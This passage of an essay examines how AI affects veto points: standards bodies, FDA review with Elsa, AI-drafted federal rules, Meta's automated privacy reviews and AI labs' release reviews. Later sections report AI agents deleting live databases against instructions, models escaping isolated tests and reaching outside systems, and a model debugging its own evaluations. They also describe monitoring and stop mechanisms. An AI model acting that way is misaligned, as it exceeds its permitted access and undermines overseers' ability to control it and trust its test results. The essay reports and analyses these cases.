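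Nottingham has built a tool that lets an AI system search the IETF's meetings, emails, drafts and ballots. His sample uses include asking it what objections a proposal is likely to meet, given earlier concerns, and asking it to describe any bias by a group's chairs. The tool could therefore help a company answer critics in advance or help a critic prepare an appeal. Nottingham also says that people increasingly understand proposals, and even consensus, through AI systems. If chairs rely on an AI summary to decide whether opposition is "sustained", an objection that the summary omits may not count.

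### Small participants

AI could make it harder for small participants to object, by speeding up drafting until they can't keep pace. ISO's twelve-week ballot doesn't get shorter because a committee writes faster. ISO and IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), a draft amendment about generative AI, was open for voting from 25 August to 17 November 2025, exactly twelve weeks. But more drafts may be open at once. Suppose a small country's only expert has 60 hours for reading during a ballot period, and each draft takes 20 hours. She can review three drafts. If committees start producing six, half go unread, unless AI also cuts her reading time to ten hours:

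60 ÷ 10 = 6

She keeps up only if AI speeds up her reading as much as it speeds up everyone else's writing. She also has to trust its summaries or spend some of the saved time checking them.

Standards bodies can also shorten the official time for objections, though so far they have done so for reasons other than AI drafting. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an "exceptional and temporary measure" to finish the standards that the EU's AI Act needs. They were responding to a legal timetable and slow committees. According to Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry*, the measure allows them to publish a draft directly after a successful enquiry vote. This skips the later formal vote, when objectors could see whether the committee had dealt with their comments. AI drafting could make such shortcuts easier to defend, because a committee that writes a text in a month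 will find it hard to justify spending a year approving it.

Easier drafting could also help the same expert to object. She may understand the patch's data format well but struggle to explain the flaw in English, and a good AI system can turn her notes into a comment that names the clause, gives a technical reason and suggests new wording. ISO disregards no votes without technical reasons, so this help could get a no vote counted. A total ban like ESTA's would take the help away from honest participants and probably do little to stop dishonest ones. John, another participant in the IETF email thread, expected people with the worst AI-written drafts to lie about them even under a milder rule requiring disclosure.

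Better writing helps only up to a point. Feng notices that AI drafts tend to hedge between positions and has to correct them. A committee may mistake a hedged objection for one it has already resolved. Large companies can use the same tools to answer every comment. If comments multiply, committees will spend less time on each, so a small country's careful objection may get the same two-line reply as a careless one. The opponents of Simon and Speck succeeded partly because they kept turning up for years, and ISO's rules still require people to do that themselves.

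I think the benefit for non-native speakers is better supported than the loss of time for objections. People like Feng already describe the benefit, while nobody has shown that AI has shortened the time for objections. But Feng is one person, and helping people write comments isn't the same as changing what committees decide.

ISO's comment files could help show whether AI tools benefit small delegations or shut them out. The files record which country made each comment, the clause it concerned and what the committee did about it. A researcher could compare committees that have an approved AI tool with similar ones that don't, before and after the tool arrived. If small delegations got more substantive changes accepted, easier drafting would be helping them. If they commented on a smaller share of the drafts open to them, the faster pace of work would be shutting them out. The number of pages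 open for comment each week would show whether the volume of text was the cause. Most of these files are not public, so the IETF's archives are an easier place to start, particularly the messages sent before a working group adopts a draft.

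## Regulators who approve products and write rules with AI

A medical regulator can keep the heart patch off the market, which a standards committee can't do by rejecting its data format. When a product needs approval before sale, the applicant has to show that it is safe, and usually that it works, and can't sell it until the regulator agrees. The FDA requires this for new drugs and the riskiest medical devices. Makers of many other devices only have to show that theirs resembles one already on sale.

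Regulators also write rules for whole industries, such as rules on how often airlines must inspect their engines. As with laws, an old rule stays in force if nobody acts.

### Reading and judgment

Companies often send the FDA more than 500,000 pages with an application, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Meet Elsa* (2025). At two minutes a page, one person would need about eight years of full-time work to read them all:

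500,000 × 2 ÷ 60 ≈ 16,700 hours

The agency has six to ten months to decide on a drug, according to Reuters. Review teams therefore divide the work, start from the applicant's summaries, and open the underlying records where something looks odd.

Some of this work is plain reading, such as finding every report of a rash, checking that a table matches the patients' records, or comparing the proposed label with that of a similar drug. Other parts call for judgment, such as deciding whether three months was long enough to reveal a slow harm, or whether a modest benefit justifies a rare but serious risk. Writing a summary falls somewhere in between, because it requires deciding what belongs together and what to leave out.

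Suppose 12 people stopped wearing the patch during the company's 400-patient trial. Their forms list skin irritation as the reason for four of them and "personal reasons" for the other eight. An accurate summary would report that 1 per cent of patients gave up because of irritation. But a reviewer who read the eight forms might find that five of those people had got tired of nurses phoning about false alarms. She would then put the share who gave up because of the product at 9 in 400, or 2.25 per cent, and might ask for a longer trial.

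Since nobody reads half a million pages, the fair comparison is between the AI system's summary and the applicant's. The applicant's summary could bury the same complaint, and the applicant has a reason to do so. An AI adviser that works for the regulator has no product to sell, and it can go through all eight forms in seconds if somebody thinks to ask.

### Elsa

The FDA launched Elsa, a chatbot for its staff, on 2 June 2025, weeks ahead of schedule (Axios, *FDA launches agencywide AI tool*, 2025). The agency said employees were already using it to speed up reviews of trial plans, shorten scientific evaluations and choose which sites to inspect. Later that month an official said AI would play no part in drug approvals (Kelly, *US FDA's Elsa AI Platform Is Not Guiding Regulatory Decisions, Official Says*, 2025). Both statements can be true if "decision" means only the final sign-off, but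 an AI summary of side effects still affects what the person signing knows.

| Date | What changed | Reported use around that time |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Elsa reads, writes and summarises | About 6,000 staff a week |
| December 2025 | Agent tools carry out tasks with several steps, including parts of pre-market review | Over 70 per cent of staff |
| March 2026 | A different AI model runs Elsa | – |
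| May 2026 | Elsa 4.0 arrives with HALO, a platform joining more than 40 data systems | Over 90 per cent of reviewers use some AI tool |

The 70 per cent comes from internal data that the FDA cited when it announced the agent tools. The 90 per cent is a claim that Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. made to Congress in April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled*. Both figures count users, so someone who asks Elsa to edit an email counts as much as someone who relies on it to summarise deaths in a trial.

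Staff soon complained about errors. Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025) relays a CNN report in which three employees said that Elsa had cited nonexistent studies or misrepresented real ones. The health department replied that CNN had taken information out of context and relied partly on disgruntled former employees. In NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’*, a reviewer said that Elsa had made up official FDA guidance, convincingly enough that colleagues searched the agency's network for it. Another reviewer, who had uploaded test reports and asked questions about them, was happy with the answers, according to RAPS (2025), the news service of a professional society for regulatory staff.

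Jeremy Walsh, then the FDA's chief AI officer, told RAPS that Elsa could not make things up when staff used it with a document library, because it then had to cite its sources. Without a library, he said, it could do so like any other language model. Requiring citations helps, but a citation proves only that a document exists. Elsa's answer may still misstate the document or leave out a more important one. Invented studies are also easier to catch than omitted ones, because a reviewer who looks up an invented study finds nothing.

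All these accounts concern the first version of Elsa, and language models have improved a great deal since. The FDA has switched Elsa from Anthropic's Claude to Google's Gemini, according to *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026). *FDA's AI Tool Can Now Review Your Submission in Six Minutes* (Wagner) dates the switch to March 2026. Reviewers who had learned where Claude tended to go wrong had to learn this again for Gemini. The FDA expects a drug maker that changes its manufacturing process to show that the drug is still the same, but no comparable test of the old and new Elsa on the same applications is public.

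HALO probably matters more than the change of model. Staff used to collect documents and upload them to Elsa, but now, in Walsh's words, "Elsa sits on top of our data". A reviewer assessing the heart patch would want the company's earlier applications, the FDA's decisions on similar devices, the trial results and any reports of malfunctions. Athni says a device reviewer had to search several systems for such records and can now query them together. This saves tedious work, but a reviewer who had searched for the files knew roughly what they contained. With HALO, one system picks the documents and summarises them, and Athni warns that a mistake in either step can spread through the rest of the review.

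The FDA promises that human experts verify all inputs, analyses and uses of the output. Taken literally, that would use up much of the time saved. Imagine a review that used to take 100 hours, 40 for finding and summarising documents and 60 for weighing them. The AI system does the first part in 4 hours, and checking its work takes 16:

60 + 4 + 16 = 80

The reviewer saves a fifth of her time. If she skips checking the AI's output, she finishes in 64 hours, but the additional saving comes entirely from trusting that output. Wagner, a lawyer who advises companies, repeats an FDA claim that some tasks that took two or three days now take six minutes. That may well be true of the searching, but it doesn't show how long the checking takes.

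Elsa, the FDA's AI tool, may have the most influence where it helps decide what gets less attention. The FDA uses AI to pick low-risk factories for a trial of one-day inspections. Sidley's *FDA's Elsa at Eleven Months* notes that investigators can extend an inspection if they find problems. But they have less time to find any. The agency could measure how often the AI's ratings are wrong by fully inspecting a random sample of the factories rated low-risk.

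At a conference in May 2026, FDA officials said that AI was not making regulatory decisions, but they would not rule it out for the future. Walsh had already described a long-term aim of receiving, reviewing and approving applications "in real time". A person probably could not weigh half a million pages in real time, so that aim would require the fifth or sixth degree of delegation, at least for some products.

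### Fewer reviewers and new bosses

In April 2025, two months before the FDA launched Elsa, the health department dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees. It began rehiring some of them in May. Many other employees retired early. The FDA's *Center for Drug Evaluation and Research & Center for Biologics Evaluation* figures cover the two divisions that review drugs, vaccines and similar products.

| | October 2024 | End of September 2025 | Change |
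|---|---|---|---|
| Drug center | 6,044 | 4,951 | −18% |
| Biologics center | 1,373 | 1,149 | −16% |

Both had shrunk a little further by the end of December 2025. In summer 2026, PharmaVoice put the number of open positions across the FDA at about 2,200, and in November Bilodeau (2026) still counted more than a thousand in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*. But vacancies are a poor measure of the damage, because abolished jobs no longer count as vacancies. The FDA also had many openings well before the cuts, when it was growing. Its chief of staff put the number at about 2,000 at a webinar then, RAPS reported. Congress's watchdog, the GAO, also found in *FDA* (2026) that the agency had struggled to recruit, keep and train staff before 2025.

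The loss of experience may matter more than the drop in headcount. Elizabeth Jungman, a lawyer who used to work at the FDA, told PharmaVoice that many managers with decades of service had left and that the remaining staff sometimes handle subjects outside their expertise. Companies report odd questions that a more experienced reviewer would not have asked. In BioCentury's *FDA staffing exodus degrading oversight* (2025), eight leaders of companies and institutions complained of slower contact with the agency and worse guidance on early trials. The FDA also needs experienced staff to check Elsa's output, because newcomers are less likely to notice when a summary leaves out something a veteran would expect to see.

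Then the people who had introduced Elsa left. Commissioner Marty Makary resigned in May 2026, and Walsh and the acting chief information officer also left. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said AI remained a top priority, but Tala Fakhouri, an AI and regulatory strategy executive, thought it was unclear who was in charge of it (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*). President Trump nominated a new commissioner in August and withdrew the nomination in November. On 30 November Kennedy named another acting commissioner, Sara Brenner (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*). Reviewers can keep using the tools every day while nobody in a permanent post is responsible for deciding how far to rely on them.

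### Speed and refusals since 2025

No public study has measured Elsa's effect on review times, refusals or errors. Figures for the FDA's overall performance are mixed.

The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* summarises an Endpoints News analysis of 53 new drugs approved that year. Only two of the reviews took more than twelve months, in both cases because the FDA extended them to assess new data. But the sample includes only approved drugs, so it would exclude any application that the agency had refused or left undecided.

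The investment bank RBC found that the FDA approved 73 per cent of applications in the third quarter of 2025, down from an average of about 87, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA drug delays rise in Q3*. Refusals rose to 15 per cent, and missed deadlines rose from an average of 4 per cent to 11. RBC blamed short staffing for the delays. Another bank, Jefferies, concluded that approvals and rejections in 2025 were in line with earlier years. Both banks may be right, because a single quarter contains few decisions.

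The FDA's own long-run figures show that it turns down about 30 per cent of original applications at the first attempt. RBC's 15 per cent is not comparable, because RBC apparently also counts requests to change drugs already on sale, which the agency approves more easily.

A shortage of reviewers can lead to more refusals. The FDA refuses a drug by sending a "complete response letter" that lists what is wrong, and the company can fix the problems and apply again. Jungman suspects that overworked staff sometimes send one to avoid missing a deadline, and says that "it is sometimes easier to get to no than to get to yes". Frances Kelsey also gained time by calling the thalidomide application incomplete, but she had doubts about the evidence. A refusal sent only to gain time delays a drug that patients may need, without protecting anyone.

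If AI saved reviewers enough time, they should issue fewer refusals of this kind. That would be a good result, but a lower count could also mean that reviewers were approving weak applications, so somebody would have to read the letters to tell the difference.

### The Transportation Department's plan

In December 2025 the US Department of Transportation showed more than 100 employees how Google's Gemini could write regulations. ProPublica described the event the following month, based on records and interviews with six staff members. The presenter said that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and said that Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft. According to meeting notes, he said he wanted rules that were "good enough" and didn't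 even need to be very good.

A federal rule has a long preamble, which explains the reasons and evidence, and a shorter text that people have to obey. At the demonstration, Gemini produced a document that looked like a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that it lacked the binding text. The presenter reportedly called most preamble text "word salad". If so, the estimate of 80 to 90 per cent may be fair for the share of the text that AI can write but too high for its share of the decisions. Most of the work in limiting pilots' flying hours, for example, goes into choosing a single number.

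Employees objected that the plan reduced them to proofreaders and that a mistake could injure or kill people. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared it to "having a high school intern that's doing your rulemaking". The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff since Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers.

Other officials doubted that the department was as far ahead as it said, and one called its claims marketing. But a staff member said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished in January 2026. Agencies do not routinely disclose which rules AI helped to write, so outsiders cannot tell whether the department has since kept to its 30-day timeline or abandoned it.

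Faster drafting can help an agency repeal a safeguard as easily as add one. An American agency generally has to follow the same steps to repeal a rule as to make one. It publishes a proposal, considers public comments and gives reasons that will stand up in court. In 1981 the Transportation Department's road safety agency dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts. The Supreme Court found the decision unlawful two years later, partly because the agency had not explained why it couldn't simply require airbags. The department issued a new requirement in 1984.

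Such explanations take work to write, which protects existing rules, including bad ones. A tool that produces a plausible explanation in 20 minutes weakens that protection, and the people in office choose what to use it for. In January 2025, Trump ordered agencies to identify ten rules for repeal for every new one. The Department of Government Efficiency hoped to use AI to help eliminate half of all federal regulations. A government with other aims could use the same software to issue safety rules that had been stuck in draft for years.

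Courts could still stop a badly reasoned repeal. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, argues that an agency must check for itself that a rule's reasoning is sound, and that just proofreading a model's draft may not be enough. He admits that no court has tested this. Ascher works for a group that wants more active regulation, but his argument would apply equally to an AI-drafted rule that imposed new burdens. It would help only if somebody sues, and objectors have a harder time reading every rule when a department issues many at once.

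### Reactors and environmental permits

In nuclear licensing, the best-known AI tools help applicants. In July 2025 Microsoft and the Idaho National Laboratory, a government research centre, announced a system that assembles the engineering and safety reports for licence applications. The system drafts these reports from earlier documents, and engineers do the analysis and correct the drafts. The company Atomic Canyon trained a search tool on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's public archive of tens of millions of pages, and the owner of California's Diablo Canyon plant adopted the tool to find records.

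Search is the less risky of these uses. An engineer who writes a chapter on cooling failures has to ask whether the backup pumps depend on the same power supply as the main ones. A model trained on many successful applications can produce a convincing chapter without anyone asking that question about the new reactor. But much of a licence application is repetition, and an engineer who spends less time on it has more time for safety questions like the one about the pumps.

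Nobody has published evidence that such tools have made a reactor review faster or safer. Reviews were already getting faster. In December 2025 the commission finished its safety evaluation of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming after about 18 months, instead of the scheduled 27. Any benefit from AI would have to be measured against that pace rather than the slow reviews of earlier decades.

Environmental permits differ because the main American law, the National Environmental Policy Act, gives no one a veto. It requires federal agencies to study a project's effects before approving it, but they may approve it even if the study finds harm. Opponents have often delayed projects by challenging incomplete studies in court. If AI can write a complete study in a week, opponents will lose much of that delay. Developers of wind farms and power lines, who also wait years for these studies, would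 benefit.

In April 2025 Trump told agencies to make more use of technology in environmental reviews. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has collected tens of thousands of past review documents and is building AI tools, called PermitAI, to search them and help with drafting and public comments. In a 2024 study led by Hung Phan, researchers there tested how well language models could answer questions about environmental impact statements. The models did better when software first picked out relevant passages than when they received the whole document. Many also did better on yes-or-no questions than on open-ended ones. Newer models handle long documents much better, so these results are a better guide to which tasks are hard than to how well a model would do now.

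Political leaders have shortened review deadlines faster than the software has improved. Also in April 2025, the Interior Department announced emergency procedures that would cut a full environmental review for some energy projects to 28 days. Officials facing that deadline will probably use whatever drafting tool is available, even if no one has tested it.

### The regulators' case for AI

Regulators can reasonably reply that unaided people miss a great deal. A scanned report from 1998 may contain a warning that nobody finds because computers can't search it, and Elsa can now convert such files into text. Walsh said that studies from Sentinel, the FDA's system for tracking the safety of products on the market, took at least three or four weeks, and that AI might produce them almost at once. That delay matters if a drug is damaging people's livers. Jodi Scott, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells, told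 PharmaVoice that in inspections AI often flags problematic files more reliably than a human auditor. She gave no figures, but her clients are the companies under inspection, so she has no obvious reason to exaggerate how well the tool works.

Robert Califf, who ran the FDA under Presidents Obama and Biden, told NOTUS that his own administration had not made full use of AI. He wanted reviewers to spend less time on tedious tasks and more on looking for fabricated data. That would strengthen the FDA's power to refuse products, since detecting invented results would give it better grounds for refusal. He worried that technology companies working inside the agency might have conflicts of interest.

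The European Medicines Agency shows how a regulator might demand evidence before relying on AI. It has given staff an AI tool for searching earlier regulatory documents, and in 2024 it published principles under which they should check what language models produce. In March 2025 its drug committee accepted AIM-NASH, an AI tool that reads biopsies to measure liver disease in clinical trials, with one pathologist checking each reading. The committee had seen evidence that this gave more consistent results than the usual method, in which three pathologists agree on a reading. More consistent measurements allow smaller trials, which could benefit patients. Regulators could test an assistant like Elsa in the same way, on old applications where they already know which products later caused harm.

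Applicants will adapt too. Hogan Lovells and Wagner both advise companies to make their submissions "AI-ready" by using terms consistently and making sure conclusions can be traced to the data. This mostly helps human reviewers as well. But companies could also learn which phrasing gets a favourable summary from the AI, and a company that files many applications would learn this faster than a small one.

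### Three explanations for weaker review

If regulators have become worse at finding problems, reliance on AI is only one possible cause.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on AI | More missed problems where reviewers use AI most | Reports of invented sources; no measurements |
| Loss of staff | Missed deadlines, odd questions, perhaps more refusals | Nearly a fifth fewer drug reviewers and support staff; more missed deadlines in late 2025 |
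| Political pressure for speed | Short deadlines, and faster decisions for favoured products or policies | Interior's 28 days, Transportation's 30 days, a disputed fast-review scheme at the FDA |

Loss of staff best explains the FDA's missed deadlines. The cuts came before Elsa, which couldn't access most of the agency's files in its first months, and companies complain about inexperienced staff. Political pressure best explains the Transportation Department's plan. Its leaders had decided that "good enough" rules would do, and they could use Gemini to write them.

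The FDA's record on political pressure is mixed. Makary had created a voucher scheme that promised very fast reviews for drugs the leadership considered important, and critics called the choices political. *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reports that the agency seemed to have shelved the scheme by November 2026. In 2025 the FDA went against its outside advisers in three of seven cases, a higher rate than in the previous five years (BioSpace, *Deep dive*). Those three could include refusals of drugs that the advisers liked. In August 2026 the agency approved a controversial cancer drug that it had twice rejected (RAPS, *This Week at FDA*). Such a reversal could come from new evidence, new managers or outside pressure. RAPS's *Study highlights difficulty of measuring non-clinical factors* describes research that found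 this kind of influence hard to measure.

Of the three causes, AI has the weakest evidence against it so far, partly because nobody has published the data that could support or refute the case. The causes also reinforce each other. An agency that loses a fifth of its reviewers and keeps its deadlines has to save time, and the remaining reviewers can easily skip checking an AI summary. A manager can then cite the AI system as a reason not to replace the people who left.

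To separate these effects, researchers could compare FDA divisions that lost similar numbers of staff but adopted Elsa to different degrees. They could check whether the heavier users raised fewer serious objections, and whether more of their approved products later needed new warnings. In September 2025 the FDA began publishing its refusal letters, which let outsiders see what reviewers had objected to. Liu reports that the FDA appears to have paused publication as well.

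## Launch decisions inside companies

Most software reaches the public without a regulator's approval. A company can usually change an app with a billion users whenever it likes, and regulators can act only afterwards, if the change breaks a law. The last people who can stop a change before release are the company's own lawyers, privacy specialists and safety staff, who examine it in a launch review. These reviews happen while the product is still easy to change. *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, by the American privacy group EPIC, notes that they can make a company add protections or change course altogether.

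### Staged rollout

Companies often release a feature to a small share of users, compare them with everyone else, and then widen the release. Software can widen it automatically, following a rule that people wrote. A typical rule might double the number of users each day unless crashes or complaints rise above a set level. Nobody makes a new decision at each stage, so this is close to the fifth degree of delegation, where the system's choice stands unless somebody objects.

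Suppose the company that makes the heart patch starts with 500 homes, then moves to 10,000, then to 200,000. Its software widens the release every week unless a patient reports a missed alarm. If a fault affects one home in 2,000, the chance that it appears in the first stage is:

1 − (1 − 1/2,000)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22

The software would therefore probably continue to the second stage, where it would almost certainly catch the fault. By then about five homes would have received a faulty patch, compared with about 100 if the company had supplied everyone at once. But the rule covers only what the company chose to count. If life insurers started asking customers for their readings, that would not make any alarm fail, so the release would continue.

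Automatic tests can also be wrong. In July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Windows customers, and about 8.5 million computers crashed. An automatic checker had passed the file because of a bug in the checker. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not repair the computers that had already crashed. Arguably the most damaging mistake was its earlier decision to treat files of this type as routine, which meant that it did not release them in stages.

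### Meta's privacy reviews

In 2019 Facebook, now called Meta, agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken an earlier privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) requires a privacy review before each "new or modified product, service, or practice". The company must assess the risks to users' information and record whether the review led to approval, conditional approval or rejection. If the risk is material, as it may be with a product for children, the company must also list any known safeguards it left out and explain why.

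Every quarter, a compliance officer sends the chief executive and an outside assessor a list of all these decisions, and the FTC can ask for a copy. The assessor examines the whole programme every two years for twenty years, and may not rely mainly on managers' assurances. Mark Zuckerberg must certify that the company complies, which exposes him personally to civil and criminal penalties, according to an FTC fact sheet. The order took effect after a judge approved it in April 2020.

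The order protects personal information, so it doesn't cover whether a feature spreads falsehoods or harms teenagers in other ways. It also doesn't require a person to carry out the review.

In May 2025, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* reported on internal documents that described a plan to automate up to 90 per cent of all risk assessments at Meta. Until then, human evaluators had conducted almost all of the company's reviews of privacy and "integrity", its word for problems such as violent content and misinformation. Under the new process, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases get an "instant decision" listing the risks and what the team had to do about them. The team would confirm that it had met these requirements and then launch. Projects with new risks could still go to human reviewers, but only if the product team chose to send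 them.

A former Meta executive told NPR that the process would mean "more stuff launching faster, with less rigorous scrutiny and opposition". Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to put privacy first. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises". NPR also reported that Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch products. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade working on public policy at Facebook, was more favourable and thought automation could remove duplicated work if humans checked it.

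Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still used human experts for new and complex issues. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, went further in an interview with the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. He confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, but said the system applied rules that people had written in advance, such as when a new product must delete users' data. He said it would send anything the rules did not cover to a human.

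Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation that October (Shibu, 2025, *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*). Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* quotes a memo in which Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy and compliance officer for products, said the company had moved from "bespoke, manual reviews to a more consistent and automated process".

The following March, Protti (2026) wrote in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that the AI system fills in forms, finds the rules that apply to a product and scans code for problems while engineers are still writing it. In most cases AI does "a first pass" and experts check its accuracy. The goal is for manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default".

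### Where the accounts conflict

The two sides agree on more than their argument suggests. Sherman confirmed how the process works and listed youth protection and AI governance among the areas it covers, two of the sensitive subjects that worried NPR's sources. A single decision within a sensitive subject, such as moving a button in an app for teenagers, can still be described as "low-risk."

| Question | NPR's documents and sources | Meta's account |
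|---|---|---|
| Who makes the decision? | An AI-driven system, after a questionnaire | People, through rules they wrote beforehand |
| Who sends a case to human reviewers? | Usually the product team | The system, when it flags a problem or no rule applies |
| Does an expert look before launch? | Not by default | Experts "double check", but Meta does not specify whether they check every case |

The first disagreement is partly about words. If an AI system reads a questionnaire and picks which human-written rules apply, Sherman can say humans decided and NPR can say the system did. But choosing the rules can determine the outcome. If a team describes a feature as "suggesting nearby friends", the system might apply the rules for friend suggestions but miss those for location data.

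Meta's statements are hardest to reconcile on the last question. In Sherman's example of automated deletion rules, as IAPP describes it, the process ends with a human review. But Meta told NPR that it audits automated decisions on projects that humans do not assess, so some projects evidently launch without a human assessment. An audit can reveal a pattern of errors, but it may come after the launch.

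The number of reviews matters here. Meta's *Privacy progress update*, an undated page on its website, puts the average at 1,800 products, features and data practices a month. If the system handled 90 per cent of them, that would be 1,620. Suppose it missed a serious risk in 1 per cent of these, and auditors rechecked one case in twenty. Even if the auditors never made a mistake, they would find fewer than one of the 16 or so missed risks each month:

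1,620 × 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.8

The same figures support Meta's best argument. Its experts would have 180 cases a month instead of 1,800, so they could spend ten times as long on each, but only if Meta kept all the experts.

The quarterly lists that the FTC order requires would show whether rejections and conditional approvals became rarer after the new process began in spring 2025. The order doesn't require the company to record who made each decision, so the FTC would also need the system's logs to see how many products launched before any expert had opened the file. Fewer rejections would not prove that the reviews had got worse, because engineers who see the rules earlier may propose fewer bad products. Experts could check the quality of the reviews by assessing a random sample of approved projects without seeing the system's answers.

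British campaigners, including the suicide prevention charity the Molly Rose Foundation, tried a different approach in June 2025 by writing to Ofcom, which enforces the UK's Online Safety Act. Their letter, *Risk assessment processes and the Online Safety Act* (Molly Rose Foundation, 2025), asked Ofcom to declare that mainly automated risk assessments would not normally meet the act's "suitable and sufficient" standard. According to *Meta denies using AI in risk decisions* (Figueiredo, 2025), Ofcom replied that the staff who complete, review and approve an assessment must sign it. A signature makes someone answerable for the assessment, but it doesn't show how much of it that person checked.

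Human reviewers at Meta had also approved chatbot rules they should have rejected. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of these internal rules, which permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children. Legal, policy and engineering staff and the company's chief ethicist had approved them. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them.

### AI agents and live code

Software companies also run a smaller review many times a day, when one engineer reads another's code before it goes live. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that the share of its code changes receiving substantive review comments rose from 16 to 54 per cent after it introduced an AI reviewer. Human reviewers had probably been skimming, because Anthropic's engineers were producing about three times as much code as a year earlier. Only a human can approve a change, but reviewers who were already skimming may skim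 even more once an AI system has read the code.

The best-known failures happened when an AI agent could change a live system without a second person's approval. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted an investor's live database, with records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to change nothing. The company then separated test databases from live ones. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour outage of one service two months earlier, after it chose to delete and rebuild the system it was working on. Amazon blamed an engineer's overly broad permissions, not the AI, and began requiring a colleague's review for access to live systems. These two incidents can't show how often agents fail or whether people would have made fewer mistakes.

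### OpenAI's release reviews

While Meta was making human review less common, OpenAI was adding reviews. In July 2026 its models escaped an isolated test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes the reviews in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

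Unlike most companies, OpenAI treats letting its own staff use a product as a launch, because the model gains access to the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Before giving staff access, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions and how easily other systems can monitor it. Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests and simulated attacks, and outside organisations test the most capable models. If the evidence is insufficient, the company may halt training or hold back a release.

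OpenAI has already stopped work at considerable cost. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training found a flaw in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. A monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the job. It then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. The company also halted the release of a new model over safety concerns, according to the headline of the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*.

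OpenAI's systems can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. They also halt a training job automatically if they detect that the model has reached the internet. This automation makes refusal faster, whereas automation in a staged rollout usually advances the release. Because a mistaken release may expose millions of people and a mistaken halt only wastes some computing time, a company has good reason to give software more freedom to stop work than to approve it.

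Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that the company's leaders can approve or reject, and a committee of the board oversees the leaders' decisions. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reads one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards, then advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy. In Tsebelis's terms, the leaders are the veto player, because a release needs their agreement but not the group's.

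### AI in the evidence for a release

Developers also use AI systems to produce the evidence that their reviewers read. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the isolation around its research systems, and uses automated attacks to test a model's safeguards before release. It requires most employees who use its coding agent to turn on Auto-Review, a tool that judges whether the agent's planned actions look risky and sends doubtful ones to the employee.

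Anthropic staff used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software for the model's own evaluations, partly because they were short of time. The company disclosed this in the model's system card, the report it published with the model in February 2026. Anthropic acknowledged that a model with bad aims could use such work to influence the tests that measure it, but did not report that this had happened.

Ordinary bugs are a more immediate concern. Suppose a test counts how often a model agrees to help with a cyberattack, and the model fixes a bug in the counting program. If the fix accidentally discards long answers, which are the most detailed and dangerous, the model will look safer than it is. Reviewers would see a lower count and have little reason to question it.

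Without AI help, developers would run fewer tests, because people cannot read the output of thousands of simulated attacks. Developers could keep using the testing software but check it on models they have trained to misbehave in known ways. If the software rates such a model as safe, they should not trust its report on the new model. They can also let outsiders examine their work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangements include rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

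OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing the most advanced training runs. Ideally they would write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and accepts that AI developers can't yet match the rigour of those industries.

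### Whose veto is it?

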